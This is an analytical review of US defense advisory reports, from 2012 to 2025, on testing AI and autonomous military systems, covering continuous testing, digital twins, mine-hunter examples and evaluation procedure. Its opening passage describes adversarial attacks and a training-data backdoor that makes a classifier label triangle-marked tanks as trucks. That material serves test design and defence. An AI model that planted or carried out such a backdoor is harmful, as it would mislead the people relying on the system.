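The committee's findings on attacks are more cautious than its recommendations. In Finding 5-1, it wrote that most research assumes the attacker has free access to the model, which is unlikely in an Air Force system with ordinary protections. In Finding 5-2, it wrote that the usual research data sets are inadequate for simulating attacks in operation, and that defenses built against known attacks do not stop new ones. Yet the committee also wrote that attacks will occur throughout an AI system's life, and it told red teams to begin by presuming them. These positions are compatible because some attackers don't need access to the model. They can change what its camera sees or corrupt its training data.

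The National Academies warned that the best available tests may not detect a backdoor planted through training data until someone triggers it. An enemy could, for example, slip altered pictures into a contractor's training data so that a classifier learns to label any tank with a small yellow triangle as a truck. Testers who showed it 10,000 tanks without triangles would see nothing wrong. More tests of the same kind would not help, so the committee had good reason to be interested in monitoring systems during use and in research on cleaning data.

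The trade-off behind Recommendation 5-1 is also easy to illustrate. Say an ordinary classifier labels 95 percent of normal pictures correctly but only 20 percent of attacked ones. A hardened version scores 90 and 70 percent. If *p* is the share of pictures under attack, the hardened version is better when

90(1 − *p*) + 70*p* > 95(1 − *p*) + 20*p*,

which means when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. Below that, hardening the classifier causes more mistakes than it prevents. The Air Force would have to estimate how often an enemy will attack before it could choose between them, and the committee found that researchers did not understand this trade-off even on their standard data sets.

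### How much testing after fielding

For AI that could kill people or cause a mission to fail, the National Academies agreed with the operational test director's office that every substantive update should go through an operational test before release. The committee called this a "mini-OT", which could take place in a digital twin and would usually become shorter as testers gained experience with later versions. Maven's record supports the expectation of shorter tests, but it also includes the late update that turned out to be worse. A test run entirely in a digital twin would not meet the statutory definition of operational testing.

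The committee returned several times to the question of how much testing is enough. It said the answer depends on urgency, risk, the users' needs and how much an update changes, and it made the question one of the champion's top priorities. But it did not combine these factors into a rule, so a tester with two days to check a retrained image classifier would still have to guess how many images to test it on.

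### The Defense Science Board's return to testing

Congress requested the Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) in the fiscal 2022 defense authorization act. It asked the board to identify duplicated work that slowed testing, compare the DoD with industry, and consider putting all test oversight in one office. A task force led by David Van Wie and Johney Green met from August 2022 to July 2023 and heard from the services' test organizations, the CDAO, Lockheed Martin, SpaceX and others.

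The board called for a "strategic shift" from testing tied to each purchase toward continuous testing. Testers would carry results from early research through development and keep collecting data while troops trained with a system and used it. They would also follow changes in enemy weapons, since a system designed against one threat may face another in its operational test years later. The task force's executive secretary, Chris Collins, came from the DoD's developmental testing office and had co-written the 2023 white paper on testing as a continuum, so this part of the advice was close to what the department's officials already wanted.

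In 2016 the board criticized the separation of developmental and operational testing but named no program that the separation had delayed. In 2024 it named one, a software program for the Air Operations Center, which plans and directs air campaigns. The team working on the software had built both kinds of testing into short development cycles, but reviews tied to fixed milestones kept new software from reaching users as fast as the team could produce it. The board did not say how much time the reviews added.

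The DoD had already created a faster purchasing route for software, but the board wrote that no weapon program was using it. This conflicts with the board's description of the Air Operations Center "weapon system" as a program on that route, unless it meant only weapons in the narrower sense. Either way, the new route had changed little for the software inside aircraft and ships. The board recommended separating safety-critical software from the rest, so that something like a new map display would not have to wait for the flight controls.

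The board rejected a single test office. It compared three arrangements and concluded that none of the reorganizations was likely to make testing faster. Merging the offices would also sacrifice the independence of operational testing. In 2016 the board had not explained how continuous testing could remain independent. In 2024 it proposed to preserve that independence by keeping the oversight offices separate and having them cooperate earlier. Nine months later, Hegseth cut the operational test director's staff.

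#### AI in five pages

AI takes up about 5 of the main text's 61 pages, where it is one example of hard-to-test technology, alongside hypersonic weapons and directed energy. Autonomy has no section of its own. No recommendation is specific to AI testing, though Recommendation 5 asks for test strategies for all critical technologies. The office that was to write those strategies later issued the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which may or may not have been a response.

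The Defense Science Board started from the DoD's AI principles, which the Defense Innovation Board had proposed. It derived from them a need for testers who understand AI, methods for finding bias and gaps in training data, and tests of whether people can shut a system down. The discussion of AI and the recommendations cite the Defense Science Board's 2018 study of software but not its 2016 study of autonomy.

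The most useful part of the discussion separates AI systems by how quickly they need updates.

| Example | Time for an update | Testing the board proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing tanks and other major equipment | Long, because the targets seldom change | Existing processes, with people conducting the tests |
| Countering roadside bombs | Days or hours | Automated tests, with a person reviewing the overall results |
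| Electronic warfare against an enemy who adapts | Too short for people to react | Limits on inputs and outputs, tested in advance, and a warning when the inputs are unfamiliar |

The board judged existing processes "generally adequate" for recognizing tanks, while the Academies' committee said that they fail for AI. The board's judgment is reasonable under its assumptions that developers have training pictures from different environments, including pictures of decoys, and that everyone knows how to measure success. But Maven's software also recognized objects in pictures, and its bad update came from staff turnover at the supplier, which can happen even if enemy tanks never change. Existing tests can catch such a fault only if someone repeats them for each version.

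Electronic warfare is a harder case. The board accepted that the system may meet situations it was not tested in and would then need "further learning or human oversight", but it had just explained that people have no time to intervene. The main safeguard is therefore the limits on the system's inputs and outputs, and the board did not say how testers could show that these are tight enough.

Its treatment of trust has a similar gap. A soldier who distrusts a system may use it anyway because nothing else is available. The board wrote that training typically handles this, but training can help only if the soldier is wrong about the system.

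The board was more enthusiastic about AI as a tool for testers. It described a scale from no AI, through AI that assists people, to AI agents that test a whole system automatically, and it expected complex systems to need such agents. It thought even safety-critical systems would probably need them eventually, under human oversight. An AI tester could try far more situations than a person, but it could also have the same blind spots as the system it tests, particularly if both learned from the same data. NVIDIA's engineers had told the Academies' committee that they check every software tool in their process for errors that could affect safety, and the AI testers the board proposed would need similar checks.

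### How a model can narrow a physical test

In digital engineering, engineers keep computer models of a system up to date from design through service, and designers and testers work from the same models and data. The Defense Science Board complained in 2016 that programs let their models go out of date. It returned to the subject in *Digital Engineering Capability to Automate Testing and Evaluation* (February 2024), a separate study directed by Congress. The board described that study as a broad look at how digital engineering could make testing faster and more efficient, and made digital engineering one of the four supports for its own proposed shift.

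The F-35 fighter is its main example. A realistic operational test might send eight F-35s against a dense network of radars, missiles and enemy aircraft. No outdoor range can provide all of this, and flying the mission outdoors could reveal what the aircraft can do. In the Joint Simulation Environment, a government-owned simulator, pilots sit in cockpits that run the aircraft's own flight software. The Navy, the Air Force and intelligence agencies supplied the models of enemy weapons and the surroundings.

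To check the simulator, its builders flew real missions, repeated them in the simulator, and compared the results. If a real F-35 detects a certain radar at 100 kilometers and the simulated one at 140, something in the model is wrong. The Air Force's operational testers accredited the simulator for the F-35's initial operational tests. Testers still need real flights, but they can use them to check the model and run the largest battles in the simulator.

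This is better evidence than the board offered in 2016, when it relied on unnamed companies and a robot simulator. It shows that simulation can help test a piloted aircraft. If AI flew the aircraft, the simulator's builders would have to compare many more decisions, and testers would have to repeat the simulated missions each time the AI was retrained.

A model-based assessment is not always cheaper than a physical test. Before the Navy put the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* through a shock trial by setting off explosives in the water nearby, estimates put the cost of a model-based assessment at about three times that of the trial. The board also reported that only 7 percent of programs under the operational test director's oversight were developing a digital twin, and that many program offices and testers lacked the training and resources to use digital engineering well.

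The board also found that about $6.5 billion of construction projects for the physical test ranges had no funding. At the recent rate of about $100 million a year, clearing that backlog would take 65 years. The board hoped digital testing would reduce the need for some physical facilities, and it supported the recommendations of the National Academies' 2021 study of test ranges.

### Confidence and speed

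The Academies' committee organized its study around how to gain enough confidence in AI. The board's assignment was to make all testing faster and more efficient. Both recommended continuous testing. The committee wanted it because models and their surroundings change, so old results stop being valid. The board mainly wanted to avoid repeating work, and saw each test as evidence that the next team could use.

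The questions also led the committee and the board to look for different faults. The committee looked for what the Air Force would need before it could believe a test result, and found that the service lacked data, skills and authority. The committee's remedies would cost money and might slow some projects at first. The board looked for delays between stages, and found them in software reviews, in research results that never reached program offices, and in threat assessments that went out of date. Most of the board's remedies would help ordinary weapons as much as AI, which partly explains why it gave AI so few pages.

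Maven's delayed update shows where the two aims conflict. The committee considered the delay a success because users did not receive a worse model, but the delay would count as a failure in a review that measured only the time from development to delivery. The board wanted the DoD to collect performance data after delivery, which could reveal faults that faster testing had missed, but it did not propose comparing those faults with the time saved.

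The committee's question has the opposite weakness, because someone who wants more confidence can always ask for another test. Without a rule for when to stop, a program manager has reason to fear that testing will never end. The board sorted systems by how quickly they need updates, which could have helped, since testers would at least know how much time they had. But the sorting would also have to account for the danger of a wrong answer. A bomb jammer may need an update within hours, but a bad update can get soldiers killed.

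## Reports from research centers, 2017 to 2026

A research center can keep the same analysts on a problem for years, whereas a Defense Science Board task force disbands after it reports. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs three federally funded research centers, has supported the DoD's developmental test office since 2009, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. From 2018, its analysts examined why autonomy is hard to test more closely than any of the boards did. Washington think tanks focused on who should fix the problem and which rules the DoD could relax.

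CNA, which runs a research center for the Navy, had concluded in an exploratory study of AI and robotics (CNA, 2017) that the DoD did not appreciate how fundamentally unpredictable autonomous systems are. The warning was fair, but it did not include anything a tester could measure. IDA's analysts tried to break unpredictability into parts.

### Why a few well-chosen tests are not enough

In *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (2018), David Tate and David Sparrow of IDA went through the stages of a typical major weapons program, from planning to service, and asked what autonomy would make harder at each one. They reasoned from how the technology works and ran no experiments. Tate is an operations researcher, and Sparrow is a physicist who once advised the operational test director on simulation.

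The paper's simplest example is a car tire. Nobody can test a tire on every combination of road surface, temperature, moisture and curve, so testers choose a small number of combinations and use statistics to estimate performance on the rest, a method called design of experiments. This works if only a few conditions matter and testers know which ones they are and where performance may change abruptly rather than smoothly. Testers know this about tires from physics, but no comparable theory exists for autonomy, so good results at two tested points are weak evidence of good performance between them.

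The lack of theory also disrupts the purchasing schedule. Unlike a bridge's traffic capacity, a robot's performance can't be calculated in advance from its algorithm and training data, so developers have to experiment. The DoD expects most experiments to end before Milestone B, the decision that separates developing a technology from engineering a product, because it can't forecast cost and schedule until they do. Tate and Sparrow expected autonomous systems to need experiments long after Milestone B. That need is a better reason for early and repeated testing than the one the Defense Science Board gave in 2016, which was largely that commercial companies do it.

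Autonomy also changes what testers have to show. A rifle's safety certification covers whether it might explode in the operator's face and whether bullets go where the barrel points. It does not cover whether a soldier will shoot a civilian, because the military relies on screening and training to prevent that. If a machine makes the decision, its designers have to prevent the shooting, and testers need evidence that they have. Tate and Sparrow call such demands "negative requirements". The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also starts from the difficulty created by removing the human operator, and calls for iterative evaluation.

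Negative requirements, which state what a system must not do, can take an impractical number of trials to test directly. To show with 95 percent confidence that a disaster happens less than once in a million missions, testers would need about three million missions without one. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, pointed out that the DoD already accepts other evidence for such claims. It fields systems containing explosives after analyses put the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million or one in ten million, although nobody could run enough tests to confirm those figures.

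The precedent is only partly reassuring. Engineers can analyze an explosive because they understand its chemistry, but Tate and Sparrow had just argued that nobody understands autonomy in that way. A similar argument about a robot would need evidence of what happens inside its software.

### How IDA separates the sources of difficulty

Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, worked backward from the decision to field a system. The official making that decision needs an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is dependable enough for a particular use. Tate asked what evidence would support that argument, what measurements would supply the evidence, and what instruments could take the measurements. The DoD's developmental test office paid for the work, and the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the department's buyers and testers, built an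 online course on it.

Tate looked for features that make a system unpredictable instead of trying to define autonomy. He listed five: too many possible states to test, abrupt changes in response, hidden reasoning, behavior that changes over time, and emergent behavior. An autonomous system with none of these features poses no new problem for assurance. Anti-lock brakes, an example from Sparrow and colleagues, control their own pumping, but they do so by comparing a simple measurement with a threshold. A program manager can check a design against this list before paying for new test methods, which was not possible with the boards' general warnings.

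The features come from what the software does. It may perceive, reason, plan, choose, learn, organize itself with other machines, or work in a team with people. Tate found that these capabilities create ten challenges for testers, which fall into four groups.

| Group | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Recording the machine's internal reasoning; linking mission results to particular autonomous functions; comparing the machine's internal picture with reality |
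| Training data | Checking the quality of the data from which the machine learns |
| Hazards | Greater safety risks; new openings for attack; emergent behavior; changes after fielding |
| Work with people | Settling operating procedures and training during design; measuring human trust |

Tate's grid of capabilities and challenges shows which problems a given system will have. For instance, it links changes after fielding to unsupervised learning, in which software finds patterns in unlabeled data, and to reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. It does not link them to supervised learning, in which developers train software on labeled examples, so the grid separates frozen models from those that keep learning. It also links changes after fielding to human-machine teams, presumably because the people in a team keep learning even when the software does not.

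Tate asserted that a machine working closely with people needs a more sophisticated assurance case than a fully autonomous one. He gave no evidence for this in the briefing, but it is plausible, because testers of a shared task have to consider everything the machine and the person might do, as well as misunderstandings between them. If he is right, adding a human supervisor can make a system harder to test even when it makes the system safer.

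### Why did the vehicle miss the mine?

Suppose the Navy tests an undersea vehicle that searches a harbor entrance for mines. Its software builds a picture of the seabed from sonar echoes, labels the objects it finds, decides where to go next, and reports suspected mines to a crew on a ship. The vehicle passes over a practice mine, and the crew does not react. The testers record a miss, but the score does not show what to fix.

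Sparrow and colleagues divide a machine's decision-making into perception, reasoning and selection. The missed mine therefore has five possible explanations: an error in any one of these three, a failed sensor, or poor teamwork between the machine and its human partners.

| Location of the fault | What happened | What testers need to have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Silt covered the mine, and no usable echo came back | The raw sonar signal |
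| Perception | The echo was clear, but the software labeled the mine a rock | The label given to each object |
| Reasoning | The software recognized a mine but took it for one it had already reported, because its estimate of its own position had drifted | The vehicle's internal map and every change to it |
| Selection | The software knew the mine was new but chose to finish the search before reporting, and its battery ran out | The options it considered and how it ranked them |
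| Teamwork | The vehicle reported the mine, but the crew overlooked it among 200 other objects on the screen | The crew's display and actions |

Each explanation requires a different repair. If the testers know only that the vehicle missed the mine, the Navy might pay to retrain the classifier even though the fault is in the navigation.

A fault in perception needs further investigation. The programmers may have made a coding error or chosen an unsuitable algorithm, or the training pictures may have shown mines only on sand, so that the software did not learn to recognize them among rocks. Sparrow and colleagues also distinguish an incorrect internal picture from an incomplete one. If the vehicle's map doesn't include the speed of the current, the vehicle can misjudge its position even when every entry on the map is right. The remedy might be another sensor, which is much cheaper to add before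 the Navy has built fifty vehicles.

The testers then have to ask whether better engineering could have prevented the miss. Sparrow and colleagues explain this with a radar that easily detects fast vehicles, confuses slow ones with objects moving in the wind, and may be unable to tell a parked one from its background. The mine hunter has similar limits. It should find a mine on flat sand, so a miss there points to a fault that engineers can repair. Among rocks, a more sensitive setting finds more mines but also flags more rocks for divers to inspect, so the Navy has to balance missed mines against false alarms. The sonar may be unable to detect a deeply buried mine, in which case the commander needs to know about the limit and further software tests would be a waste.

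These distinctions mattered in practice in 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. Early news reports suggested that the car had detected her but taken no evasive action. Sparrow and colleagues suggested that the software may have mistaken her for a harmless object, predicted that she would be out of the way in time, or been designed to leave braking to the human driver. They called this speculation because investigators had not finished. The crash was consistent with each of these explanations, and only records of the car's internal state could show which was correct.

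Tate wanted those records even when a system passes. He argued that testers should care whether the system did the right thing for the right reasons, because the reasons carry over to situations nobody tested. His example was PilotNet, an experimental NVIDIA program that steers a car from camera images. Researchers who traced which pixels influenced its steering found that it made almost no use of the road surface and relied on features that mark the road's edges. A tester who knows this would want to try the car on a road with no clear edge.

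The plan's weak point is its need to see inside the software. MITRE found in 2019 that methods for explaining neural networks gave only approximations. A machine may also represent the seabed so differently from a person that testers cannot easily compare its representation with the real seabed. Tate and Sparrow expected contractors to resist as well, since a company may see the DoD's instruments as an attempt to obtain trade secrets that the contract did not cover.

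### Searching for the worst conditions

IDA's analysts wanted to keep the old methods. Tate matched the ten challenges with nine kinds of test method, including four familiar ones, such as simulation and surveys of operators. The newer ones included formal methods, which use mathematical proof, and adversarial testing, in which software searches for conditions that make the system fail.

His example of adversarial testing is the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed. The tool takes results from simulated missions, estimates performance between the simulated points with a statistical technique called Gaussian process regression, and looks for places where performance changes steeply. If the mine hunter found 92 percent of mines on a 10-degree slope and 55 percent on a 12-degree slope, the tool would plan extra tests around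 11 degrees while still covering the other slopes.

This uses a limited number of range days much better than random sampling does, but the first simulations must be close enough to the failure conditions to show performance declining toward them. If the vehicle fails only between 20.1 and 20.2 degrees and does well at 20 and 21, the results will not direct the tool to test that range.

IDA also criticized how the DoD divides up the assessment of a system. Separate authorities certify safety and security, and IDA found their work poorly integrated with development and with other testing. Tate thought that one case for overall dependability would be easier to make than several separate ones, because the same features of autonomy cause trouble in all of them. For example, a classifier that mistakes mines for rocks is a safety problem for the next ship, and a security problem if an enemy learns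 how to cause the mistake. Tate wrote that he was asserting the advantage of a single case "without proof". To test the idea, the DoD would first have to get several offices to give up some control.

Another IDA team, which specialized in operational testing, worked on similar questions. In *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy*, Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2019) wrote that the central difficulty was developing trust in a system's decisions across every situation it might meet. They said their proposed reforms were not final. Yevgeniya Pinelis, a co-author of the 2019 briefing, appears to be the Jane Pinelis who was working at the JAIC by 2020. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) is the first half of a two-part roadmap for testers on how to assess whether AI and autonomous systems are effective. Laura Freeman, another co-author of the 2019 briefing, later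 led research at Virginia Tech, which the operational test director sponsored and the Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2024) published.

### A diagnosis turned into procedure

MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), a federally funded research center, gave testers instructions they could follow with existing tools. With support from the under secretary for research and engineering, the laboratory reviewed how machine-learning researchers evaluate their models and selected practices for the DoD to adopt. It had observed that the defense community did not follow these practices "in many cases", though it named no program.

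The procedure starts with the test set, the examples on which an evaluator scores the model. The set should cover the important kinds of target, sensor and environment, in roughly the proportions expected in use. Since nobody knows those proportions exactly, the laboratory also advised scoring the model separately on different parts of the set. For example, suppose the mine hunter's classifier labels 1,000 sonar images, 100 of which contain a mine.

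| Seabed | Images | Mines | Mines found | False alarms | Images labeled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | 800 | 80 | 76 | 8 | 98.5% |
| Gravel | 150 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 97.3% |
| Rock | 50 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 82.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 88 | 13 | 97.5% |

The contractor can truthfully advertise an accuracy of 97.5 percent, even though the classifier misses seven out of ten mines on rock. An enemy who learned of this weakness would lay mines among the rocks. Even the accuracy for rock alone obscures the missed mines, because 40 of the 50 rock images contain no mine. A program that never reported a mine would score 80 percent on them, almost as much as the classifier. The evaluator therefore needs both the share of mines found and the share of correct labels for each type of seabed.

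Ten mines are too few to measure the weakness well. If the classifier finds 3 of 10, its true rate on rock could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. If it finds 30 of 100, the range is 21 to 40 percent. The laboratory argues for large test sets for this reason. Each condition needs its own large sample, so good test sets are expensive.

The evaluator must also keep the test set from the contractor developing the model, as Maven's testers did. Otherwise a good score may mean only that the model has memorized the images. The evaluator can send the contractor images without labels and score the answers, or have the contractor give the government the model to test. If the contractor receives the full test set, the laboratory advised using a completely new one for the next test. It also suggested asking the contractor to predict the score beforehand. If the contractor expects 95 percent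 and the model scores 80, the model is probably fitted too closely to its training data.

The evaluator next tests small changes to the images, for example by adding increasing amounts of noise to the sonar signal and plotting performance at each level in a "robustness curve". Classifier A might find 95 percent of mines in clean images, 88 percent with slight noise and 61 percent with moderate noise, while classifier B finds 91, 89 and 84 percent. The laboratory would choose B, although A does better on clean images. It wanted evaluators to try both random changes and the worst changes a computer can find for each image. The worst case can reveal a vulnerability even if no enemy is likely to exploit it.

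The last tests use data from outside the conditions the developer designed the model for, such as images from a new sonar or of a new type of mine. Performance will usually fall, and the laboratory allowed a lower pass mark when the new data are very different, but let the evaluator decide how much lower. Testers also need experts and intelligence reports to decide which new conditions are realistic, and neither can supply pictures of a mine that an enemy has kept secret.

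These tests measure a model's answers. Sparrow and colleagues had argued that such "black box" testing could not establish that an autonomous system's decisions are dependable. Both positions are reasonable for the mine hunter. The laboratory's procedure would expose the classifier's failure on rock with little effort, before the vehicle enters the water. To find out that the vehicle ignores a mine because it has recorded the mine as already reported, testers would need the records of internal reasoning that IDA wanted. In 2021 those were much harder to obtain than a better set of images.

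### Trust as an argument for speed

The think tanks wrote for officials and members of Congress and gave more attention to how fast the DoD could field AI. In *Building Trust Through Testing*, published in October 2020, Haines and two members of the consulting firm WestExec Advisors, Michèle Flournoy and Gabrielle Chefitz, argued that a robust system for testing AI would increase trust and so speed up its deployment. Pinelis spoke on a panel about the report hosted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*.

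The report repeated familiar findings that AI is brittle, suitable data are scarce, and AI systems are complex. According to CSET's *Former National Security Leaders Want DOD to Work More Collaboratively*, its recommendations included new structures for test teams, money from Congress for test tools, and much more coordination among the DoD's testers. The timing gave the report unusual influence because some observers considered Flournoy the favorite to become defense secretary if Joe Biden won the election that November. Biden chose Lloyd Austin instead, but Avril Haines, a former deputy national security adviser under President Obama, became director of national intelligence in January 2021.

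The argument that testing speeds deployment holds if distrust is what keeps commanders from using AI, and if the systems pass their tests. But Project Maven's testers delayed an update because it was worse than the version it would have replaced. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, Tate argued that there is more than one kind of trust and that designers cannot build any of the important kinds into a machine. For example, a test report might persuade the official who approves the mine hunter but not a sailor who has seen it miss a mine.

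### Two think-tank reports in March 2025

*Safe and Effective* (2025), by Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, takes up several of IDA's ideas. Much as Tate had proposed, it recommends that the DoD identify troublesome systems by their characteristics rather than by a definition of AI. Programs with those characteristics could then get extra resources and oversight early, while older, well-understood kinds of automation would avoid needless scrutiny.

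CNAS also wanted contracts to require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that raise new concerns. Otherwise testers might not know to look for "hidden AI." If the mine hunter's maker added a learned model to the navigation software without saying so, testers might test it like ordinary code. Disclosure is a smaller demand than access to the model's internal reasoning, so companies have less reason to refuse it.

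The DoD's ethical principles are well known but hard to test. CNAS wanted policy offices and engineers to translate words such as "equitability" into measures that testers can check. It also wanted program offices to keep revising their measures with testers and operators, because a better score for one software module may not improve mission performance.

The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, published *Commission on Software-Defined Warfare* (McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin, 2025) in the same month. The report draws on more than seventy interviews and consultations, including with current and former defense officials, congressional staff and allied embassies. RAND's 2019 assessment of the DoD's position on AI, which Congress requested, also relied on interviews. Interviews are a good way to learn where officials meet delays, but they cannot show whether the delayed software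 worked well.

Mark Esper, a former defense secretary, was one of the commission's three chairs, and Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, was a member. The commission also had more than twenty industry commissioners, from companies such as Lockheed Martin, Scale AI, Helsing and Skydio. It had outside sponsors, but the authors wrote that the analysis and recommendations were theirs alone.

One of its nine recommendations concerns testing. Whitney McNamara and colleagues found that the DoD usually turns first to live ranges, which it built decades ago for other technology. Worries about secrecy keep many developers from experimenting freely there, and testers lack the data and tools to learn quickly from the results. At the launch, McNamara said that if a drone misbehaves over a rented field, "the field doesn't tell you why", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Experts* reported.

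Her point is close to IDA's, but it does not favor simulation as clearly as she suggested. Engineers can explain a failure in a live test if the drone records its internal state, and they cannot explain one in a simulation if they are unable to inspect the software being tested. Simulation does let them easily repeat the failure with one condition changed, which often helps them find the cause.

### Offices, money and rules

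The reports differ on who should be in charge. McNamara and colleagues gave the main role to the Test Resource Management Center, which would provide digital test facilities to offices that buy commercial technology and help set up joint teams of developmental and operational testers who share data and tools. The commission had an unwritten rule against proposing new organizations. Flournoy and colleagues, by contrast, proposed new team structures. CNAS divided the work among program offices, engineers, testers and the services because it held that no single part of the DoD could be responsible.

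A central office makes the most sense for tools that many programs need. The mine hunter, a torpedo and a submarine drone could all use one accurate model of currents and seabeds, which is why CNAS asked the DoD to provide common, validated simulation tools. But if the central office also wrote every test set, it would depend on the services for most of the knowledge it needed. The people who know what a mine looks like among rocks, for example, work for the Navy.

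Flournoy and colleagues looked to Congress for money. MIT Lincoln Laboratory asked for investment at the start of a project and warned that people under cost and schedule pressure are tempted to take shortcuts with test sets. McNamara said the Atlantic Council's commission had steered away from "thinking that we could throw money at some of these problems". Yet she and her co-authors wanted the DoD to "resource" the test center "effectively", and they did not estimate the cost. Digital ranges need programmers, computers and fresh data every year, so this recommendation would need a budget even if it created no new office.

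The reports disagree most over how far to loosen the rules. CNAS proposed a limited change in which the DoD would adapt its test safety policies to uncrewed systems. In 2012 the Defense Science Board had described range officers who destroyed uncrewed vehicles for leaving a scripted path. A crash with nobody aboard may cost money without killing anyone, so testers can reasonably accept more risk to the vehicle, but people on the ground or in nearby boats still need the same protection.

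McNamara and colleagues went further and proposed that the test center work with industry on measures for "vendor self-certification", which they expected would stop the DoD from being a bottleneck. Companies with their own mature test facilities could certify that their products met thresholds the center had helped to set. Many of the companies represented on the commission could benefit from such a rule.

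MIT Lincoln Laboratory had advised against relying on developers in this way. It welcomed their own assessments but wrote that these "should not replace" verification by a separate evaluator, because a developer has a strong motive to meet the evaluator's criteria. The bad update to Maven supports this advice. Its supplier had not tested it enough, so the supplier's own certification would have given little assurance. The government could let companies run most tests and check some of the results with images the companies have never seen. The commission's recommendation on testing does not include this check.

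## Which diagnoses recurred and where the studies disagree

The advisory studies published between 2012 and 2024 share many complaints about testing. The table below compares seven studies, or groups of studies, on eleven complaints. "Finding" means the authors explicitly described the problem or predicted it for systems that did not exist yet. "Rec." means they only recommended a remedy, and a dash means they did neither.

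A complaint counts only if it concerns testing. In slides on its 2012 study, for example, the Defense Science Board urged the government to attract AI and software engineers. It meant the technical workforce in general, so the row on skilled testers has a dash for that year. The innovation board's column includes MITRE's assessment, and NSCAI's column includes its 2020 memos.

| Diagnosis | Defense Science Board, 2012 | Defense Science Board, 2016 | Institute for Defense Analyses, 2018–19 | Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | NSCAI, 2020–21 | National Academies, 2023 | Defense Science Board, 2024 |
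|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing treated as a one-time event | – | Finding | Finding | Finding | Finding | Finding | Finding |
| Split between developmental and operational testing | – | Finding | – | Rec. | – | Finding | Finding |
| Too many conditions to test | Finding | Finding | Finding | Finding | Finding | Finding | Finding |
| Weak or outdated models | Finding | Finding | – | Rec. | Rec. | Rec. | Finding |
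| Missing test data | – | Rec. | Finding | Finding | Rec. | Finding | Rec. |
| No agreed metrics | Rec. | Rec. | Rec. | Rec. | Finding | Finding | – |
| Untested adversary action | – | Finding | Finding | Rec. | Finding | Finding | Finding |
| Unmeasured human and machine teams | Rec. | – | Finding | – | Finding | Finding | – |
| Too few skilled testers | – | – | – | Finding | Finding | Finding | Finding |
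| Inadequate ranges and test facilities | Finding | – | – | Finding | Finding | Finding | Finding |
| Scattered responsibility | – | Rec. | Finding | Finding | Rec. | Finding | – |

Some cells in the table could reasonably have been filled in differently, and two findings in the same row can differ. For example, the science board objected in 2016 to the boundary that the DoD had drawn between developmental and operational testing, while the Academies' committee found that there is no clear boundary between the two for AI.

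The complaint that there are too many conditions to test appears in all seven studies. The complaint that the DoD treats testing as a one-time event appears in all but the 2012 task force's study, probably because the task force was thinking mainly of vehicles that choose their own routes, and a vehicle that runs fixed code does not need a new test every month.

The complaint about test ranges appears five times, but it covers several faults. In 2012 the complaint was that safety officers destroyed vehicles for leaving a scripted path, and by 2024 it was that billions of dollars in construction was unfunded. Funding that construction would not change the safety rule. The complaint about enemies is more consistent. Five of the studies warned in some form that an enemy will create conditions the testers did not try, and the innovation board recommended red teams.

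The studies first report a shortage of skilled testers in 2019, and they first explicitly identify the lack of agreed metrics in 2021. Both problems are easier to notice once people are trying to test real AI. Earlier panels had little such experience to draw on, because Project Maven began in 2017 and the JAIC in 2018.

In 2023, the Academies' committee complained about metrics, human-machine teams, and scattered responsibility. The science board's study a year later raises none of these complaints, though nothing suggests that the DoD had solved the problems by then. The board was looking for delays, so it would not have picked up a missing metric.

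### How much the repetition proves

Agreement among experts is strong evidence only if they reached their conclusions separately. Suppose a panel will report a certain fault nine times in ten if the fault is real, and three times in ten if it is not, because experts sometimes repeat what they have read. One such report triples the odds that the fault is real, so someone who started at even odds would become 75 percent sure. Reports from six panels working separately would multiply the odds by 3⁶, or 729, and make that person 99.9 percent sure. If five of the six panels took the finding from the first, their reports would add no evidence, and the person should remain 75 percent sure.

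The studies are only partly independent of one another. MITRE noted that its view of lifecycle testing matched the science board's 2016 recommendation. The National Academies' committee quoted NSCAI's call for a new type of testing and wrote that it "echoes" the commission's recommendation for a continuous testing framework. The committee had its own evidence from the Air Force, but its agreement with NSCAI on this point is not fully independent.

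Several people also worked on more than one of the studies. Robin Murphy worked on the science board's studies in 2012 and 2016 and on the Academies' study in 2023. Paul Nielsen helped lead the 2016 study and took part in the innovation board's work on AI principles. Eric Schmidt chaired the innovation board and NSCAI. In 2019 he was also a technical adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI*. Jack Shanahan directed Maven and the JAIC, then served on the Academies' committee and the Atlantic Council's commission.

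This overlap is reasonable because few people know both AI and weapons testing, and a panel without them would make more mistakes. But it means that one person's experience can appear in several reports. Maven's late update, for example, is a real case, but it counts as only one no matter how many panels describe it.

The panels also heard from many of the same offices. An official from the operational test director's office told GAO that the test community already knew about the problems described in the science board's 2024 report. This could be confirmation from people who do the testing, or the board could have been repeating what testers had told it.

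This matters more for some complaints than for others. Anyone can confirm by arithmetic that a truck facing 20 conditions, each with five possible values, has more combinations than testers can try, so that complaint would be sound even if only one panel had made it. An auditor can check a reported shortage of skilled testers by counting them. The claim that one-time testing misses serious faults is harder to check, because it depends on what happens to systems after they are fielded, and the panels had very few fielded AI systems to study.

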